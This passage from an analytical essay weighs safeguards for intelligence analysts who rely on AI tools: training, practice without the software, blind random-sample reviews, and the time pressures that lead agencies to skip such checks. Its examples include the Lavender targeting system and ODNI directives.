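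According to the essay, modest training should be enough for AI-facilitated output. Analysts could do part of the work by hand and compare the results. For AI-generated output, they would need to judge whether the tool suits the question, whether its training data resemble the present case, and what the output represents. For example, an analyst might learn to ask whether a score of 0.8 is a probability or only a measure of resemblance to past cases.

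The distinction is helpful, but the essay goes too far in claiming that people can't compare their own findings with AI-generated ones. People who can't repeat a calculation may still be able to check its answer. Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza, which nobody could do by hand, but an investigator could look into a few hundred of those people and see how many were militants. Checking by hand also requires analysts who can still do the work, so this kind of training offers less protection if their skills have faded.

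*Understanding AI-enabled Outputs* (Ellison, 2026) is a companion introduction for analysts without a technical background. The essay itself is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and it reports no trial of the training it recommends. The earlier experiment on recognising AI-generated images shows only that a course can improve one narrow skill. Horowitz and Kahn's survey gives some reason for caution, since people with a moderate background in AI were the most easily swayed by AI advice. A short course might move beginners into that group, though the survey compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone.

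### Practice without the tool

An agency could have analysts regularly do some of their work without analytic software. Imagery analysts would search unmarked pictures, and all-source analysts would read some routine reports in full, which is probably how many learned what is normal in their area. This is meant to preserve the skills they need when the software fails and to help them notice when it is wrong.

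No intelligence service appears to have published a trial of this. ODNI's AI directive requires agencies to give their staff AI-related skills, but does not require them to maintain the skills that AI might replace.

The studies of doctors give only a rough idea of how much unaided practice might be enough. If AI caused the fall in the Polish doctors' unaided detection, their regular practice without AI was not enough to prevent it. Neither the Polish nor the Norwegian study compared different amounts of practice, so an agency could not use them to choose between one unaided day a week and one a month. To find out, it could randomly assign teams different amounts and test everyone later.

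Practice could easily become a formality if managers choose easy images or nobody scores the results. On real work, an unaided analyst may also miss a vehicle that the software would have found. The analyst could avoid both problems by searching first and then switching on the software's marks. These would immediately show her some of the vehicles she had missed, but not any that the software had missed too.

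### Independent review of a sample

In a sample review, people pick some of the software's results at random and work through the original evidence without seeing what the software concluded. The sample should include items that the software rejected, because a filter's most serious errors may be among them.

The closest reported example is the Israeli army's check of several hundred Lavender results before it approved the lists. It is unclear whether anyone repeated the check when the army changed the cut-off score. The check measured the software's accuracy, but nobody has reported whether such reviews reduce mistakes.

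American agencies must audit their AI and review their finished products. These checks have a similar purpose to redoing the analysis from the original evidence, but neither ODNI directive requires a reviewer to do that. An audit could also pass a system whose records are in order but whose labels are wrong.

Reviewing a random sample of database entries can reveal that some are wrong, but it doesn't correct errors outside the sample. Suppose that software has confirmed 5,000 entries and that 100 of them (2%) are wrong. A random sample of 300 would contain six wrong entries on average, and the chance of it containing none is well under 1%. The agency would learn that the database contained errors, but about 94 wrong entries would remain. At half an hour each, the 300 checks would take one analyst 150 hours, or nearly four working weeks. To protect the people in one particular clinic, the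 agency would have to act on the result, for instance by rechecking every old entry before anyone could put it on a target list.

### Time, and the temptation to skip checks

In principle, the software could free up the time for these safeguards. CETaS cites an estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that AI could save an all-source analyst more than 45 days a year. With eight-hour days, that is 360 hours, a fifth of which would allow 144 half-hour checks. The estimate comes from a 2019 report that *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs* describes as "somewhat ebullient and optimistic", and an agency could just as easily use the time to produce more.

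CETaS itself warns that checking AI output by hand could cancel out the time saved. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It*, an analyst may now receive a machine's findings in seconds but then wait hours or days for other agencies' comments, source checks and approval. An impatient manager could see those steps as the remaining delay to remove.

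A serious objection is that people drop checks just when an error would do the most harm. At Minab, commanders passed over warnings already in the system. Directive 203 requires analysis to be timely as well as careful, so an analyst under pressure can cite timeliness to justify less careful work. *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the White House is also demanding speed. In *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026), CIA director John Ratcliffe says "We have to move fast" and rejects waiting for a risk-free approach.

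The objection applies most strongly to checks at the moment of decision, such as opening a provenance display or listening to an expert briefing. Training, unaided practice and sample reviews take place beforehand, so a sudden war cannot undo work already done. But they are easier to cut from a budget, and their results go out of date. For example, a review in spring offers little assurance about a building that changes owners in summer. Agencies could at least measure how often people skip each check by logging every omission and comparing quiet weeks with busy ones.
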